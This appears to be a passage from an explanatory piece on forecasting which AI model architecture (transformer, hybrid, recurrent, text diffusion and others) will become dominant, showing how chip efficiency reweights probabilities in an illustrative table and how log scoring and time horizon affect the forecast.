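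The forecaster then looks for methods that can't use the operations the chip runs efficiently. For each one, the forecaster checks whether the chip or just a missing kernel is responsible, since AI agents may be able to write the kernel. Steinkraus and colleagues were too pessimistic about support vector machines, so it is safer to sharply lower a method's probability of becoming dominant than to set it to zero.

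The forecaster divides the rest of the probability among the remaining methods using other evidence, such as results at several sizes, and has to reserve some for a method that nobody has listed. If a dominant design lasts 20 years on average, the chance of a replacement within two years is about 10%, which is a reasonable starting point.

The numbers in the table are invented. The forecaster cuts the poorly fitting group to a tenth of its original probability, keeps the reserve fixed, and scales up the others in proportion.

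| Design | Before considering chips | After considering chips |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 27% | 33% |
| Recurrent layers only | 9% | 11% |
| Text diffusion | 9% | 11% |
| Methods that make little use of matrix multiplication | 18% | 2% |
| Something not on the list | 10% | 10% |

Knowing about the chips lets the forecaster nearly rule out the poorly fitting methods, but it doesn't help them choose between a transformer and a hybrid. It can also make the forecast worse. A common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. By this rule, the second column scores better on average only if the true chance of a poorly fitting method winning is below about 8%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is higher should reduce the probability of those methods by less.

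A longer forecast should have a larger reserve and a smaller cut, because the same 20-year average gives a 39% chance of a replacement within ten years, and most chips by then will use designs that nobody has started yet. The shift to reasoning models is a reason to forecast the source of progress separately from the dominant method, since the leading model in 2028 could still be a transformer even if most of the improvement comes from how developers train it.
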